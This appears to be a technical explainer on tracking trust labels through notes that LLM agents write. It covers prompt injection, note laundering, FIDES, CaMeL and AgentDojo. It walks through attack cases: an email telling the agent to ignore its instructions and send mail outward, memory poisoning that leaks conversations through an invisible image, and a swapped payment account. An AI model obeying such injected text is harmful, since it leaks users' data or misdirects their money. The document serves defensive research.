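# Propagating taint and trust labels through text that language-model agents write

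## What are trust labels, and why do an agent's notes need them?

A trust label is metadata that records how far a computer system may trust a piece of data. The simplest scheme has two values, trusted and untrusted. Security engineers have used such labels since the 1970s under the name information-flow control (IFC). Each item of data carries a label, anything the system computes from that item inherits the label, and the system checks the labels before doing anything risky. An untrusted label that spreads this way is called taint.

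Researchers now apply the method to language-model agents, programs in which a large language model chooses actions such as searching the web, sending email or paying a bill. Agents complicate the method because they also write text. An agent can read a web page and save a summary to a file, and weeks later that agent or another one can act on the file. Researchers have not settled which label the summary should carry or how to keep the label on it.

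### The agent loop

An agent runs a model in a loop. The application sends the model a list of messages and a description of the available tools, which are functions such as "read emails" or "send message". The model returns either a prose answer or a request to call a tool with particular arguments. The application, never the model, runs the tool, appends the result to the list and sends the list back. This repeats until the model returns a final answer. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe a list in which each message has one of four roles: system for the developer's instructions, user for the person's request, assistant for the model's output, and tool for results. Before each call to the model, the application flattens the list into a single string.

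One request can set off many rounds of this. According to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, which describes the company's coding agent, each new request also brings the earlier messages and tool calls back into the prompt. The prompt can't grow forever because every model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can handle in one call, so agents write things down. For example, Anthropic offers a memory tool that lets its Claude models create and edit files that are stored outside the context window and persist between conversations. A note is any text that an agent writes and stores for later use, such as a summary, a memory entry or a line in a to-do file.

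### Prompt injection

Once the application has flattened the messages, the model has only text to work on. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) traces the central weakness of agents to models having no formal way to tell instructions from data. This allows prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, an email or a shared file. When an agent fetches the content, the model may follow those instructions as though the user had typed them.

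In a typical case from Costa and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails tells the model to ignore its instructions and send the top message in the mailbox to an outside address. The agent can read the mailbox and send mail, so the attacker needs nothing else. Training and filters make such attacks fail more often, but they can't guarantee that every attack fails.

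### The supplier note

In a hypothetical case, an agent that handles purchasing for a small firm reads the website of a supplier, Acme, and stores the note "Acme now takes payments at account 4417". Weeks later the user says "pay Acme's invoice". The agent finds the account number in its notes and pays.

Acme may have changed banks, or somebody may have broken into its website, or the agent may have landed on a copy of the site. By the day of the payment, the agent can't tell which from the note, a short factual sentence in its own style, from its own files, with no web address. The note also contains no instruction, so a filter that scans for injected commands would find nothing.

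In the first session, the application could identify the text as web content because it arrived as the result of a web-browsing call. In the later session, the same content comes from the agent's own store, next to notes that the user dictated, and the model cannot tell them apart. The problem is worse if the application loads stored notes into the system message, which Costa and colleagues, like many designers, treat as trusted by default. The untrusted content has lost its label because the agent rewrote it, which is usually called laundering.

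### Labels, lattices and joins

In IFC, the web-browsing tool is a source, a place where untrusted data enters the agent. The payment tool is a sink, an operation where such data could do harm, and paying is a consequential action, a tool call with effects worth guarding. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, which presents the company's prototypes to developers, describes the method in three steps. The system labels data on arrival, propagates the labels to everything derived from it, and checks them before each tool call, then allows the call, blocks it or asks a human. The attacker cannot alter the labels, and the check does not depend on the model's judgment, so writing cleverer injected text does not help the attacker. This works only if the note still has its label weeks later.

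Labels describe two separate properties of data. Integrity concerns who may have influenced the data, and confidentiality concerns who may read it. The supplier note has low integrity and needs no secrecy, because anyone can read Acme's page. The firm's payroll file has high integrity and needs secrecy, because only the owner edits it or is allowed to see it.

To combine labels a system needs an ordering of them. A lattice is a set of labels with an order, written ⊑, in which any two labels have a least upper bound. That bound is their join, written ⊔: the least restrictive label that is still at least as restrictive as both. (A full lattice has greatest lower bounds too, but label tracking can do without them.) The smallest integrity lattice has the elements T for trusted and U for untrusted, with T ⊑ U. Trusted data may flow anywhere, while untrusted data may not flow into a place reserved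 for trusted data. Its joins are

T ⊔ T = T, T ⊔ U = U, U ⊔ U = U.

The user's payment request has label T, and the supplier note has label U. A payment call that the model derives from both has label T ⊔ U = U. Costa and colleagues propose a policy for consequential actions that allows a call only if the join of the labels on the call and all its arguments is T. This policy blocks the payment, so the agent has to ask the user.

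Finer labels name people. Costa and colleagues work through the case of two documents, x and y, and a text derived from both:

| | Label on x | Label on y | Label on the derived text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity: possible writers | {A, B, C} | {B, C, D} | {A, B, C, D} |
| Confidentiality: permitted readers | {A, B, C} | {B, C, D} | {B, C} |

For integrity, the join is the union of the sets of parties who could have tampered with each document. Any of them could have affected the result, so combining documents lowers trust. For confidentiality, the join is the intersection of the sets of permitted readers, so only those who could already see both documents can see the result. With only two labels, the join is the more restrictive one, but with sets it can be stricter than either input.

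Confidentiality labels are useful even when nobody is attacking. In Microsoft's example, Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered email. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who may not see the figures yet, has written to ask about them. Once the agent has read both messages, only people allowed to read both may read what it drafts. That leaves {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the system will not let the agent reply to Marco unsupervised.

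### Where the rules come from

The lattice comes from work on military secrecy. In *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), Denning looked for rules that would keep classified data out of unclassified files even when it passed through many intermediate steps. She defined information as flowing from one object to another whenever the first affects the value of the second. Her argument for the join, which sets the class of a result from the classes of its inputs, is based on consistency. If a system permits the assignment c := a + b, it must also permit c := a, since anybody can get that result by running the first assignment with b set to zero. The class of a result must therefore be at or above the class of every input.

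Denning also noticed that data can leak without anyone copying it. Take the statement "if a = 0 then b := 0", and let b start out at some other value. Whoever looks at b afterwards learns whether a was zero. She called this an implicit flow. Agents have plenty of them, because an untrusted email can determine which tool the agent calls next without a word of it appearing in the call. (Noninterference, the strict property under which protected inputs make no visible difference at all, rules these flows out too.)

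A year later, MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), which Kenneth Biba wrote for the US Air Force, treated integrity separately. His example was a database of interstate transport routes. Anybody may read it, but very few people should be able to change it because emergency logistics depend on it, and no single secrecy level expresses both requirements. Biba's strict rule reverses the secrecy rule, so a process may read only data at its own integrity level or above, and may write only at its own level or below. Under his less strict low-water mark rule, a process may read anything but drops to the lowest level it has read. Biba gave trusted data the higher level and took the minimum when combining data. Papers on agents tend to put untrusted data at the top instead, so that the same join works for both integrity and confidentiality.

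Biba's theorem about the low-water mark applies to stored notes. If one process reads an object and writes a second, another process reads the second and writes a third, and so on, the last object has an integrity level no higher than the first. Acme's page, the first session, the note, the later session and the payment order form such a chain, and the theorem holds for any number of links as long as the system applies the rule at every one. Biba disliked that a process that reads one low-integrity file loses the right to change higher-integrity ones and cannot regain it without a restart.

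### Following data through a program, and through a model

These rules became practical in ordinary software because a program's code shows which values go into which results. *Stack-based access control and secure information flow* considers a command that strings together a patient's name, address and HIV status. The level of an expression is the join of the levels of its parts, so the string takes the high label of the HIV field. Without that field, the string has a low label, although the record in memory still contains the diagnosis. In 1977 *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* described a check of this kind that was simple enough for most compilers to perform during their normal analysis of the code. Other systems use taint tracking, which marks each value while the program runs and passes the mark along with every operation. Denning describes an early design for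 it, Fenton's Data Mark Machine, which tagged memory locations and also kept a label for the program's current position to catch implicit flows.

A language model offers no comparable way to trace where its text came from. It computes each new word from all of the preceding text, so tracing the arithmetic behind a sentence leads back to every word in the context. Suppose the context holds both Acme's page and the user's calendar, and the agent writes the note "Meeting with Priya moved to Thursday". A person would guess that the page didn't influence the note, but no assignment in the code confirms this, and the page might have contained an instruction to falsify calendar entries.

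Costa and colleagues therefore give the model's response the join of the labels on everything in the query. They call this sound but possibly too conservative. This rule labels the calendar note untrusted even if the page didn't influence it, which is over-tainting.

### Origin and truth

A trust label records where data came from, not whether it is true. The note about Acme's move to account 4417 is untrusted even if Acme really has moved. If the user dictates the number and swaps two digits, the note is trusted but wrong. Biba stated explicitly that a system with integrity keeps to some standard of behaviour, which need not be a good one. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) survey provenance, the record of where data came from and what it was derived from. They distinguish what influenced an output from what supports it, and observe that a false memory item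 can cause an action while supporting nothing.

Purdue University's lecture slides *Integrity* point out that someone can introduce bad data without having read any, whereas they can't leak a secret they haven't read. A model that makes up an account number after reading only trusted inputs therefore produces a false note that is labeled trusted. Labels guard against outside influence, so a firm that worries about its model's own mistakes needs other checks.

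The untrusted label need not be permanent. The user might compare 4417 with a signed contract and approve it. Deliberately raising a trust label according to set rules is called endorsement. Finding the same number on a second web page should not be grounds for endorsement, because the attacker may control that page too.

### AgentDojo

Much of the evidence on defences comes from one benchmark, AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs released in 2024. It simulates four environments with working tools and realistic dummy data. A user task is an ordinary request, such as paying the bill in a given file. An injection task is an attacker's goal, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The benchmark plants the attacker's text where outsiders could plausibly put it, for instance in an email body or a web page, and pairs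 every user task with every injection task in the same environment:

| Environment | User tasks | Injection tasks | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team chat, web pages) | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

These counts are for the first version. Costa and colleagues report 36 injection tasks for the same 97 user tasks, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 combinations, so the raw numbers of successful attacks can't be compared directly across papers.

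Researchers usually report three figures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of pairs of a user task and an attack in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects. The targeted attack success rate is the share of those pairs in which the attacker's goal is achieved. Ordinary code scores each case by checking the state of the environment afterwards. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because an injection might hijack the judge too.

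In the benchmark's 2024 tests, every model solved less than 66% of the tasks even without an attack. Attack success varied greatly by environment, reaching 92% against GPT-4o in the Slack suite. Those models are long out of date, but the benchmark is still in use. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models from six providers on all four suites.

AgentDojo comes without trust labels, so anyone testing labels on it has to supply them. Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every data field that at least one injection task targets. This gives a clear baseline, but it also gives the defence information about where attacks can appear that no real deployment would have.

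The other feature is time. The first version gives the agent one task and then stops. Its designers acknowledged that it did not cover a user who gives several tasks in a row without clearing the context, where an injection could tell the model to wait for a task that brings the right tools. The supplier note involves a longer wait, during which the text sits in a store. It also resembles an attack in which the injected text merely changes a result, such as by getting a hotel recommended through its own listing. The designers thought even strict isolation of the planner, the model that chooses the tool calls, would miss this kind of attack. The agent that pays account 4417 calls the tool the user wanted, for the supplier the user named, but with the wrong account number.

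## Should a note inherit the lowest label in the model's context?

The simplest rule gives the note about account 4417 the join of all the labels in the model's context, so a single untrusted item makes the note untrusted. (The "lowest" label is the least trusted one, which is at the top of the lattice because T ⊑ U.) Costa and colleagues built this rule into FIDES, their system for tracking labels through the agent loop.

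### The loop in FIDES

In the basic version, one turn of the loop goes as follows.

1. A message arrives with a label. The system message and the user's request normally start as trusted and public. Tools label their own results, either as a whole or field by field, so an email can have a trusted timestamp and an untrusted body.
2. The application adds the message to the history and updates one label for the whole history. If that label was ℓ_h and the new message has label ℓ, it becomes ℓ_h ⊔ ℓ.
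3. The application sends the history to the model and gives the reply the history's label, joined with the label on the tool descriptions. Those are normally trusted, so they change nothing.
4. If the reply requests a tool call, the application copies the reply's label onto the choice of tool and onto every argument.
5. A policy check looks at these labels. If the call fails the check, the tool does not run.
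6. If the call passes, the tool runs. Its result takes the join of the labels on the call, on the arguments and on every stored item that the tool may read. Every stored item that the tool may write takes the same label.

Step 6 extends the rule to notes. Saving a note is a tool call, so the note is stored with the label of the context that produced it. When a later session reads the note, the result adds that label to the new history. The step is conservative about tools as well as models, because it counts everything a tool may read, even if the tool doesn't read all of it on a given call.

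Microsoft has put versions of this into its products. According to Microsoft, GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent, has an experimental mode that keeps one context label, updates it after every tool result and attaches it to every call.

### Two notes from one context

Suppose the user asks the purchasing agent to update the firm's file on Acme. The agent looks Acme up in the official company register, which the firm trusts, and then opens Acme's website.

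| Item added to the context | Its label | Label of the history afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | T | T |
| User's request | T | T ⊔ T = T |
| Company register entry | T | T ⊔ T = T |
| Page from Acme's website | U | T ⊔ U = U |

The agent now writes two notes. The first, "Acme now takes payments at account 4417", comes from the website. The agent copies the second, "Acme's registered office is 12 Mill Lane", word for word from the register entry. Both notes have the label U. That is right for the account number, but the address came from a trusted source. If the user later asks the agent to post a signed contract to Acme's registered office, the address will be an untrusted argument, and a policy that protects contract posting will stop the call.

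If the agent had saved the address before opening the website, the history and the note would both have had label T. Once the page arrives, everything the agent writes in that run is untrusted unless the developer explicitly drops the page's content. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), which introduces the FIDES feature in the company's Agent Framework, lists this as a current limitation. Microsoft is considering labels that apply to single messages, or that weaken when the application compacts the history.

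The result also depends on someone having labelled the website, because the same framework treats unlabelled tools as trusted and public. If a developer forgets to label the browsing tool, both notes are labelled trusted, including the one with the account number.

### Why a faithful copy is not enough

A few lines of code could confirm that the address note matches the register entry, but a match isn't enough to restore the trusted label, because it shows only where the words came from. The register might list two companies called Acme, and an attacker's page might persuade the agent to copy the wrong company's address. The note would still match the register, even though the attacker influenced which address the agent chose, which is an example of Denning's implicit flows.

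The main argument for inheriting the lowest label is that any word in the context may have affected any word in the output. Asking the model whether an untrusted page influenced the note can't rule this out, because the model computes its answer from the same context, and the page may include text an attacker wrote to shape that answer.

Several designs from 2026 follow the argument. *SPA* (2026) covers agents that keep data from one request to the next. It gives the output of a quarantined model, a separate model without tools, the combined label of its inputs and of any condition that decided whether the step ran. A summary of a low-integrity email therefore has low integrity. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) keeps trust labels in platform metadata that the writing model can't edit. The model may write in the note that the number came from the register, but the check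 before a tool call ignores that sentence.

*ClawMMU* (Hu, Mohammadi et al., 2026) goes further and treats the model itself as an input of the lowest authority. Authority runs from Evidence, which the model may read but never act on, up to Policy, which the owner has approved. Anything the model writes stays Evidence until the owner raises its level, even if everything in the context was trusted. The address note would therefore be untrusted regardless of when the agent saved it. In return, the scheme stops the agent from acting on an account number that the model made up, which FIDES would label trusted if the context was clean. Hu and colleagues have not yet implemented the design.

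### How labels pile up

The argument against the rule is that it gives most notes a lower label than they need. As a rough illustration, suppose each item in a context has a 5% chance of being untrusted, independently of the others. A note written from n items is then trusted with probability 0.95ⁿ, about 36% for 20 items and 8% for 50. The problem gets worse over time because an agent that reads one untrusted note at the start of a session writes only untrusted notes for the rest of that session.

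In *AgentKernel*, a design for an agent operating system, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) consider an even coarser rule that gives everything derived from a session the session's worst label. They call it sound but "unusable" because one untrusted web excerpt taints the entire session's memory. FIDES is a little finer, as the address example shows, but has the same problem after the first untrusted item. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Costa and colleagues found that reading the file lowered the context's integrity, which blocked most of the banking actions that were supposed to follow, such as scheduling a payment.

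Labeling almost every note untrusted can also weaken security, because the label no longer distinguishes the account number from the address. The user gets an approval request for both and may learn to approve without looking, which is the confirmation fatigue that Costa and colleagues hoped to reduce. The full version of FIDES reduces this problem by keeping untrusted tool results in variables that the planner doesn't see.

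### Other ways to choose the label

System designers have tried other rules. The table shows how each would label the two notes, assuming the page did not influence the address.

| Rule | Account number (from the website) | Address (from the register) |
|---|---|---|
| Join of the whole context | U | U |
| Writer: the firm's own agent wrote it | T | T |
| Judged content: it looks harmless | T | T |
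| Channel of arrival: it came from the agent | T or U, depending on how the system rates the agent | Same as the account number |
| Demonstrated influence | U, if the test detects the website | T, if the test is accurate |

*SuperLocalMemory* (2026) stores each memory with the identity of the agent that wrote it and that agent's trust score at the time. This helps against an agent that turns hostile. In one test, an agent that behaved normally and then began to write contradictory entries lost 72% of its trust score. But the purchasing agent isn't hostile. It accurately records what it read, so its score stays high and the false account number is stored with that high score.

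*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, the University of California San Diego and elsewhere, analyses a real attack of this type, in which a malicious website or document planted instructions in the "Memories" feature of ChatGPT's macOS app. The app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker's server by putting them in the address of an invisible image. The researchers point out that memories would presumably count as a trusted record of the user's preferences, so third-party text should never have been able to change them.

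Labelling by writer makes more sense when the writers are people. GitHub's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a system that rates comments and code changes partly by their author's relationship to the project. Content from the project's owners and collaborators is rated "approved", while content from an anonymous newcomer is rated "none". GitHub acknowledges that content from a compromised maintainer account would still be rated "approved". GitHub also raises content from its own bots, including Copilot, to "approved". Under the published rules, a comment that Copilot wrote after reading a stranger's bug report would seem to get a higher rating than the report itself.

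*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tested a memory product from the author's own company that screens each entry before storing it. The screen caught 83% of indirect prompt injections and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless texts full of suspicious words. Karunanidhi then had a model write plain false statements, such as that the user had 15 Spotify playlists instead of 20. The screen refused none of the 360 false entries, which made up 1.2% of the stored memories but cut the system's accuracy on a standard test of long-term memory from 85% to 30%. Similarly, the screen would need to know Acme's real account number to recognise that "Acme now takes payments at account 4417" is false.

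Labeling text by its channel of arrival works well for raw data, and it is how FIDES gives the register entry and the website different initial labels. But both notes arrive through the same channel, the agent's own writing tool, so this rule can't separate them. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* addresses a similar problem with tools. It applies the label "trusted tool" only to the tool's identity, and if such a tool reads outside data, the results take that data's label.

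**Demonstrated influence** is the only rule in the table that could get both notes right. Siddiqui and colleagues, cited by Costa and colleagues, find the messages that influenced a reply and then regenerate the reply from those messages alone. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) passes taint on only where the source causally contributed to the new text, and attaches a confidence score between 0 and 1. *GIF* (2026) measures how much the model's output changes when each part of the input is slightly disturbed. Zou and colleagues label each memory by the passages that support it, and admit that an attacker who blurs the boundaries between passages can get a label that is too trusting. They accept this risk because a separate layer limits what tools can do. Joining the labels of the whole context avoids this weakness because it doesn't require working out which passage mattered.

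*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concludes that, for now, we can only assume a model's output carries the union of its input labels. The paper calls the result "label explosion", where every item ends up with every label and tracking becomes useless. It suggests research on graded labels that estimate how much an output reveals about each input. Other proposals are to remove or alter an input and measure the effect on the agent's actions, or to study the model's internals in enough detail to build a simpler algorithm that ordinary information-flow control could track. None of these yet gives a guarantee against an attacker who adapts to it.

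Endorsement is a more immediate remedy. In *PerMIT* (2026), an untrusted memory becomes trusted only after the system displays it and the user confirms it. The system then copies exactly the displayed text into a new trusted entry and leaves the original untrusted. The user could approve the Mill Lane address this way, but would have to answer one more question. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also considers digital signatures, which could justify a less restrictive label for, say, a supplier's signed documentation. But a signature only proves who published a document and doesn't prove that its content is safe or correct.

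### What an untrusted label forbids

How much over-tainting matters depends on what the label prevents. Costa and colleagues give two example policies. The first, which blocked the payment to Acme, lets a consequential action run only if the call and all its arguments are trusted. The second covers disclosure, and lets a call send an argument to a channel only if everyone who can read the channel is allowed to read the argument. An injected instruction can still trigger a message under this policy, but the message reaches only people who were already allowed to see its contents.

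One policy keeps the account note out of payments, while the disclosure policy lets it go anywhere because it contains no secrets. Costa and colleagues also treat queries to the model and replies to the user as inconsequential, so the agent may read the note, reason about it and tell the user, "Acme's website lists account 4417. Should I use it?" Whoever writes the policies also has to decide whether saving a note is consequential. If it is, an agent that has opened a web page can no longer take notes. Letting the agent save the note with its untrusted label avoids that.

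Some systems also use trust labels to restrict what an agent reads. GitHub's filter removes anything below a minimum trust level before the agent sees it, much like Biba's strict rule. A high minimum suits a code-review agent, which can work from merged code alone. An agent that sorts incoming bug reports needs a lower minimum, because strangers write many of the reports.

Karunanidhi measured what happens when a memory system ranks untrusted entries lower in its search results. At the product's default setting, the penalty made no detectable difference. A stronger penalty raised accuracy under attack from 32% to 70% in a collection where most untrusted entries were harmless. But when the correct answers had also arrived through untrusted channels, the search found none of them for any of 120 questions, and accuracy fell to 4%. A firm that learns its suppliers' opening hours from their websites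 would have the same problem retrieving them.

Letting an agent show untrusted text is risky because people act on what they read. Microsoft's example policy for team chat lets an agent with an untrusted context post a message if every member of the channel may read the content. The purchasing agent could post account number 4417 to the finance team, and a colleague could pay it by hand. The colleague's only protection would be a label next to the number, if the chat application shows one. In their AgentDojo results, Costa and colleagues did not count an injection as successful if it only altered text, without changing the agent's actions or leaking anything.

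## How can an agent use untrusted data without letting it steer the plan?

In a basic agent, the planner reads every tool result, so one untrusted web page makes every later tool call untrusted. Several designs keep the page out of the planner's context and give the agent other ways to use its contents.

### Two models

In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed the dual-model pattern. A planner reads only trusted text and chooses the tool calls, while a quarantined model without tools reads the untrusted text. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find meeting notes in Google Drive and send a summary to a colleague. Without reading the notes, the planner decides to fetch them, have the quarantined model summarise them and send the result. If the notes contain an injected instruction, the quarantined model may follow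 it but has no tools to act with.

The planner refers to text it can't read using variables, which are names for values that the application stores. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), Willison's version also let the planner see restricted answers from the quarantined model, such as a choice from a fixed set of categories.

The pattern protects the choice of tools, but an attacker can still change the values passed to them. Suppose the user asks the purchasing agent to pay Acme at the account on its website. The planner fetches the page, has the quarantined model extract the account number and pays it. If someone has tampered with the page, the money goes to the wrong account even though the agent followed the right plan.

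### CaMeL's plans in code

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, adds checks on the values. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's design as follows.

1. The planner reads the user's request and writes the entire plan as a program in a restricted form of Python, which excludes arbitrary while loops, for example.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
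3. When the plan needs something from untrusted text, the program calls the quarantined model like any other function and stores the answer in a variable.
4. The interpreter attaches two capabilities to each value. *Sources* records where the value came from, and *Readers* records who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in Python inspects the tool, its arguments and their capabilities, and either allows or denies the call.

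One policy lets the agent change a password only if the new password came from the user. A similar policy on payments would stop the transfer to Acme, because the website is one of the sources of the account number. Capabilities can also differ between parts of a single result. For example, a calendar event's description may be trusted if the user wrote it and untrusted if a guest did.

CaMeL's planner has to write the code that handles a tool's output before seeing any of that output. Like CaMeL's designers, Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore had to add each tool's output format to its description. In their tests, most of the failures on harmless tasks happened because the agent couldn't add a step when a tool result showed that the task needed one.

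Untrusted data can't change the program, but it can affect which parts of it run. If the program contains an "if" that depends on an email, the email's author can choose which branch runs. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. They also report a criticism by Garby and colleagues that CaMeL's interpreter misses some of this influence. A variable can keep a trusted label even though its value depends on an untrusted condition (an implicit flow, in Denning's terms), especially when the program skips the branch that would have changed it.

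### How FIDES hides results

FIDES doesn't need a complete plan in advance. Its planner chooses one call at a time and may see some results before making the next choice. An earlier kind of planner put every tool result into a variable, but Costa and colleagues hide a result only if showing it would lower the trust label of the context. With ℓ_h as the label of the history, the full version works like this:

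1. A tool returns a result in which each field has a label ℓ.
2. If ℓ ⊑ ℓ_h, the application adds the field to the history as it is, because the join with ℓ_h would change nothing.
3. Otherwise the application stores the field and its label in a new variable and adds only the variable's name to the history.
4. The history keeps the label ℓ_h, and the planner chooses the next call.
5. If the planner uses a variable as an argument, the application replaces the name with the stored value just before the call. The value brings its own label with it.

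When an email arrives in a trusted context, the planner receives the trusted timestamp and a placeholder for the untrusted body. If the context is already untrusted, the planner receives the body too, because hiding it would no longer protect anything.

With variables, the choice of tool and each argument can have different labels, unlike in the basic version of FIDES. Suppose the planner sends a summary of a web page to the user's manager. The choice of tool and the recipient are trusted (T), and the message is untrusted (U). A policy can require the tool choice and recipient to be trusted while letting the message contain web text.

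The planner also has two tools for working with variables. The query tool sends a question and some variables to the quarantined model. The answer goes into a new variable, whose label is the join of the context's label and the labels of the variables it sent. The inspect tool shows a variable's contents to the planner and adds the variable's label to the context, which can restrict everything the agent does afterwards.

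### Three email tasks

Costa and colleagues compare planners on three requests. They count a tool call as safe if the model generated it from trusted inputs, and they treat the emails as untrusted.

In an email-forwarding task, the user asks the agent to read the top three emails and send them to someone on Slack. A basic planner reads the emails and copies them into the message, so it decides to send the message in an untrusted context, which breaks the rule. A planner with variables stores the emails in the variable #read_emails_0 and passes that name to the Slack tool without seeing the contents.

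**Summarise emails.** The user wants a summary of their emails posted to Slack. The planner can't write it without reading the emails, so it has the quarantined model write it and passes the resulting variable to the Slack tool. The rule holds because the planner chose both steps before anything untrusted reached it. Instructions in an email could still make the quarantined model return an empty summary. A stricter policy that also required trusted arguments would prevent this, but would block accurate summaries too.

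**Create an event if an email asks for one.** The agent must check the top three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. The planner now needs to know something about the emails before it can choose its next call. In FIDES it proceeds in five steps:

1. Read the emails into a variable.
2. Ask the quarantined model whether they contain a meeting request, and force the answer to be true or false.
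3. Inspect the answer.
4. If it is true, ask the quarantined model to extract the details of the event.
5. Pass the details to the calendar tool as a variable.

Strictly, step 3 breaks the rule, because an untrusted value enters the planner's context. Costa and colleagues argue that a policy can allow this, since one true-or-false value is unlikely to carry a prompt injection. They record each value's type in its label so that a policy can make the exception. An outsider can still get an event into the calendar by asking for a meeting, which is what the user requested.

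A task is data-independent if the same sequence of tool calls completes it whatever the tools return, with variables standing in for the contents. It is data-dependent if different data require different calls. Forwarding and summarising emails are data-independent, while creating the event is data-dependent.

| Planner | Forward emails | Summarise emails | Create event if asked |
|---|---|---|---|
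| Basic | Breaks the rule | Breaks the rule | Breaks the rule |
| Variables only | Safe | Must inspect the emails, which breaks the rule | Must inspect the emails, which breaks the rule |
| Variables and quarantined model | Safe | Safe | Can't choose the next call |
| Inspection of a true-or-false answer added | Safe | Safe | Safe if the policy accepts that answer |

Some kinds of work need the exception more often than others. Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's user tasks by hand and found that 5% of workspace tasks and 10% of travel tasks were data-dependent, compared with 44% in banking and 43% in Slack.

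### Results against attacks

Costa and colleagues tested their planners on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The attacker knew which tools the agent had and planted instructions to call them in a particular order. The table shows the number of successful injections after the researchers' corrections, with the benchmark's raw count in brackets.

| Planner | Without policy checks | With policy checks |
|---|---|---|
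| Basic | 152 (160) | 0 (20) |
| Tool filter | 20 (25) | not tested |
| Variables only | 0 (12) | 0 (14) |
| FIDES | 21 (23) | 0 (3) |

The tool filter uses the model to choose, at the start, which tools the task needs and removes the others. Without policy checks, FIDES did only about as well, because nothing then stops its planner from inspecting an untrusted variable and following instructions in it. With checks, even the basic planner let no attacks through, so the variables in FIDES mainly help the agent finish more tasks while the checks are on.

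The corrections matter because the raw counts with checks on were above zero. After examining the successful injections by hand, the researchers removed three kinds:

- AgentDojo counted some blocked attacks as successes. One Slack test checks only whether the agent requested an invitation for an outsider, even if the policy then stopped the invitation.
- The policy permitted some of the attackers' goals, such as adding a calendar event with no participants, or posting a message without links to people who could already see its contents.
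- Some injections changed only the text of an answer, for example by making the agent recommend a particular place.

The blocked attacks don't belong in the count, but whether to make the other two corrections depends on what counts as harm. An attacker who puts a false event in someone's calendar has succeeded even if no data leaked. Attacks on text matter more for an agent that takes notes, because an attacker who can change a summary can change the agent's memory.

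The policies in these tests were also looser than the strict one that blocked the payment to account 4417. Moving money, deleting email or changing a password required only a trusted choice of tool, whatever the labels on the arguments. Sending a message required either a trusted choice of tool, or recipients who could already read the contents and no untrusted link in the message. Only adding people to a calendar event had to pass both the integrity check and the confidentiality check.

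### Notes from a clean context

Suppose the user asks the purchasing agent to note what Acme's website says about payments, and then to record Acme's registered office from the company register. With FIDES' variables, the agent could do this in four steps:

1. The agent opens the website, and the application stores the untrusted page in a variable.
2. The quarantined model summarises the payment information, and its answer goes into another untrusted variable.
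3. The planner calls the note-saving tool with that variable as the text. The call is trusted and the text is not, so the application stores the note with the label U.
4. The planner looks up Acme in the register, sees the trusted entry directly and saves the Mill Lane address with the label T.

Under the basic version, the address was untrusted because the page was already in the context. Here the page never reaches the planner, so it can't influence which address the planner copies. The website also can't make the agent save an extra note, because the planner chose to save this one on the user's instructions. But whoever controls the site can influence what the summary says. It might give a false account number or contain an instruction for the next model that reads the note. If the user had asked for a note only when the payment details had changed, the page's contents would also have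 determined whether the agent saved one.

Weeks later, the user says "pay Acme's invoice". If the store has kept the label, FIDES hides the note in a variable. The planner can have the quarantined model extract the account number and pass the result to the payment tool. The choice to pay is labeled T (trusted), but the recipient is labeled U (untrusted). The strict policy blocks this payment, but the policy that Costa and colleagues used for payments in their AgentDojo tests would allow it, because it ignores the labels on arguments. Keeping untrusted text out of the planner's context therefore doesn't protect the firm from a false account number unless the payment policy also requires a trusted recipient.

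If the planner inspects the note instead, it reads whatever the attacker put there, and the context becomes untrusted. Both the strict policy and the looser one then block the payment and every later consequential action. Quarantine in the first session doesn't help if the application loads stored notes into the system message without labels, because the context keeps the label T and the checks have nothing to detect.

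Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia, an agent on top of FIDES that can ask the user to endorse a variable before the agent inspects it. In their example, a harmless but untrusted email lists ten tasks. If the planner reads it without endorsement, the user has to approve each action the planner then takes, which could mean ten questions. Endorsing the email takes one question, and the context stays trusted. The user has to endorse text carefully, because any instruction in it also becomes trusted.

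Prudentia's planner also sees the labels and policies. To inspect a variable, it must justify doing so and list the calls it intends to make afterwards. It can skip endorsement when the rest of the task needs no consequential action. The application then reveals all the hidden variables at once, because hiding the others has no further benefit once the context is untrusted.

### Text passed between agents

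A planner that reads an old note is in much the same position as an agent that receives text from another agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL doesn't remain secure when one agent delegates work to others.

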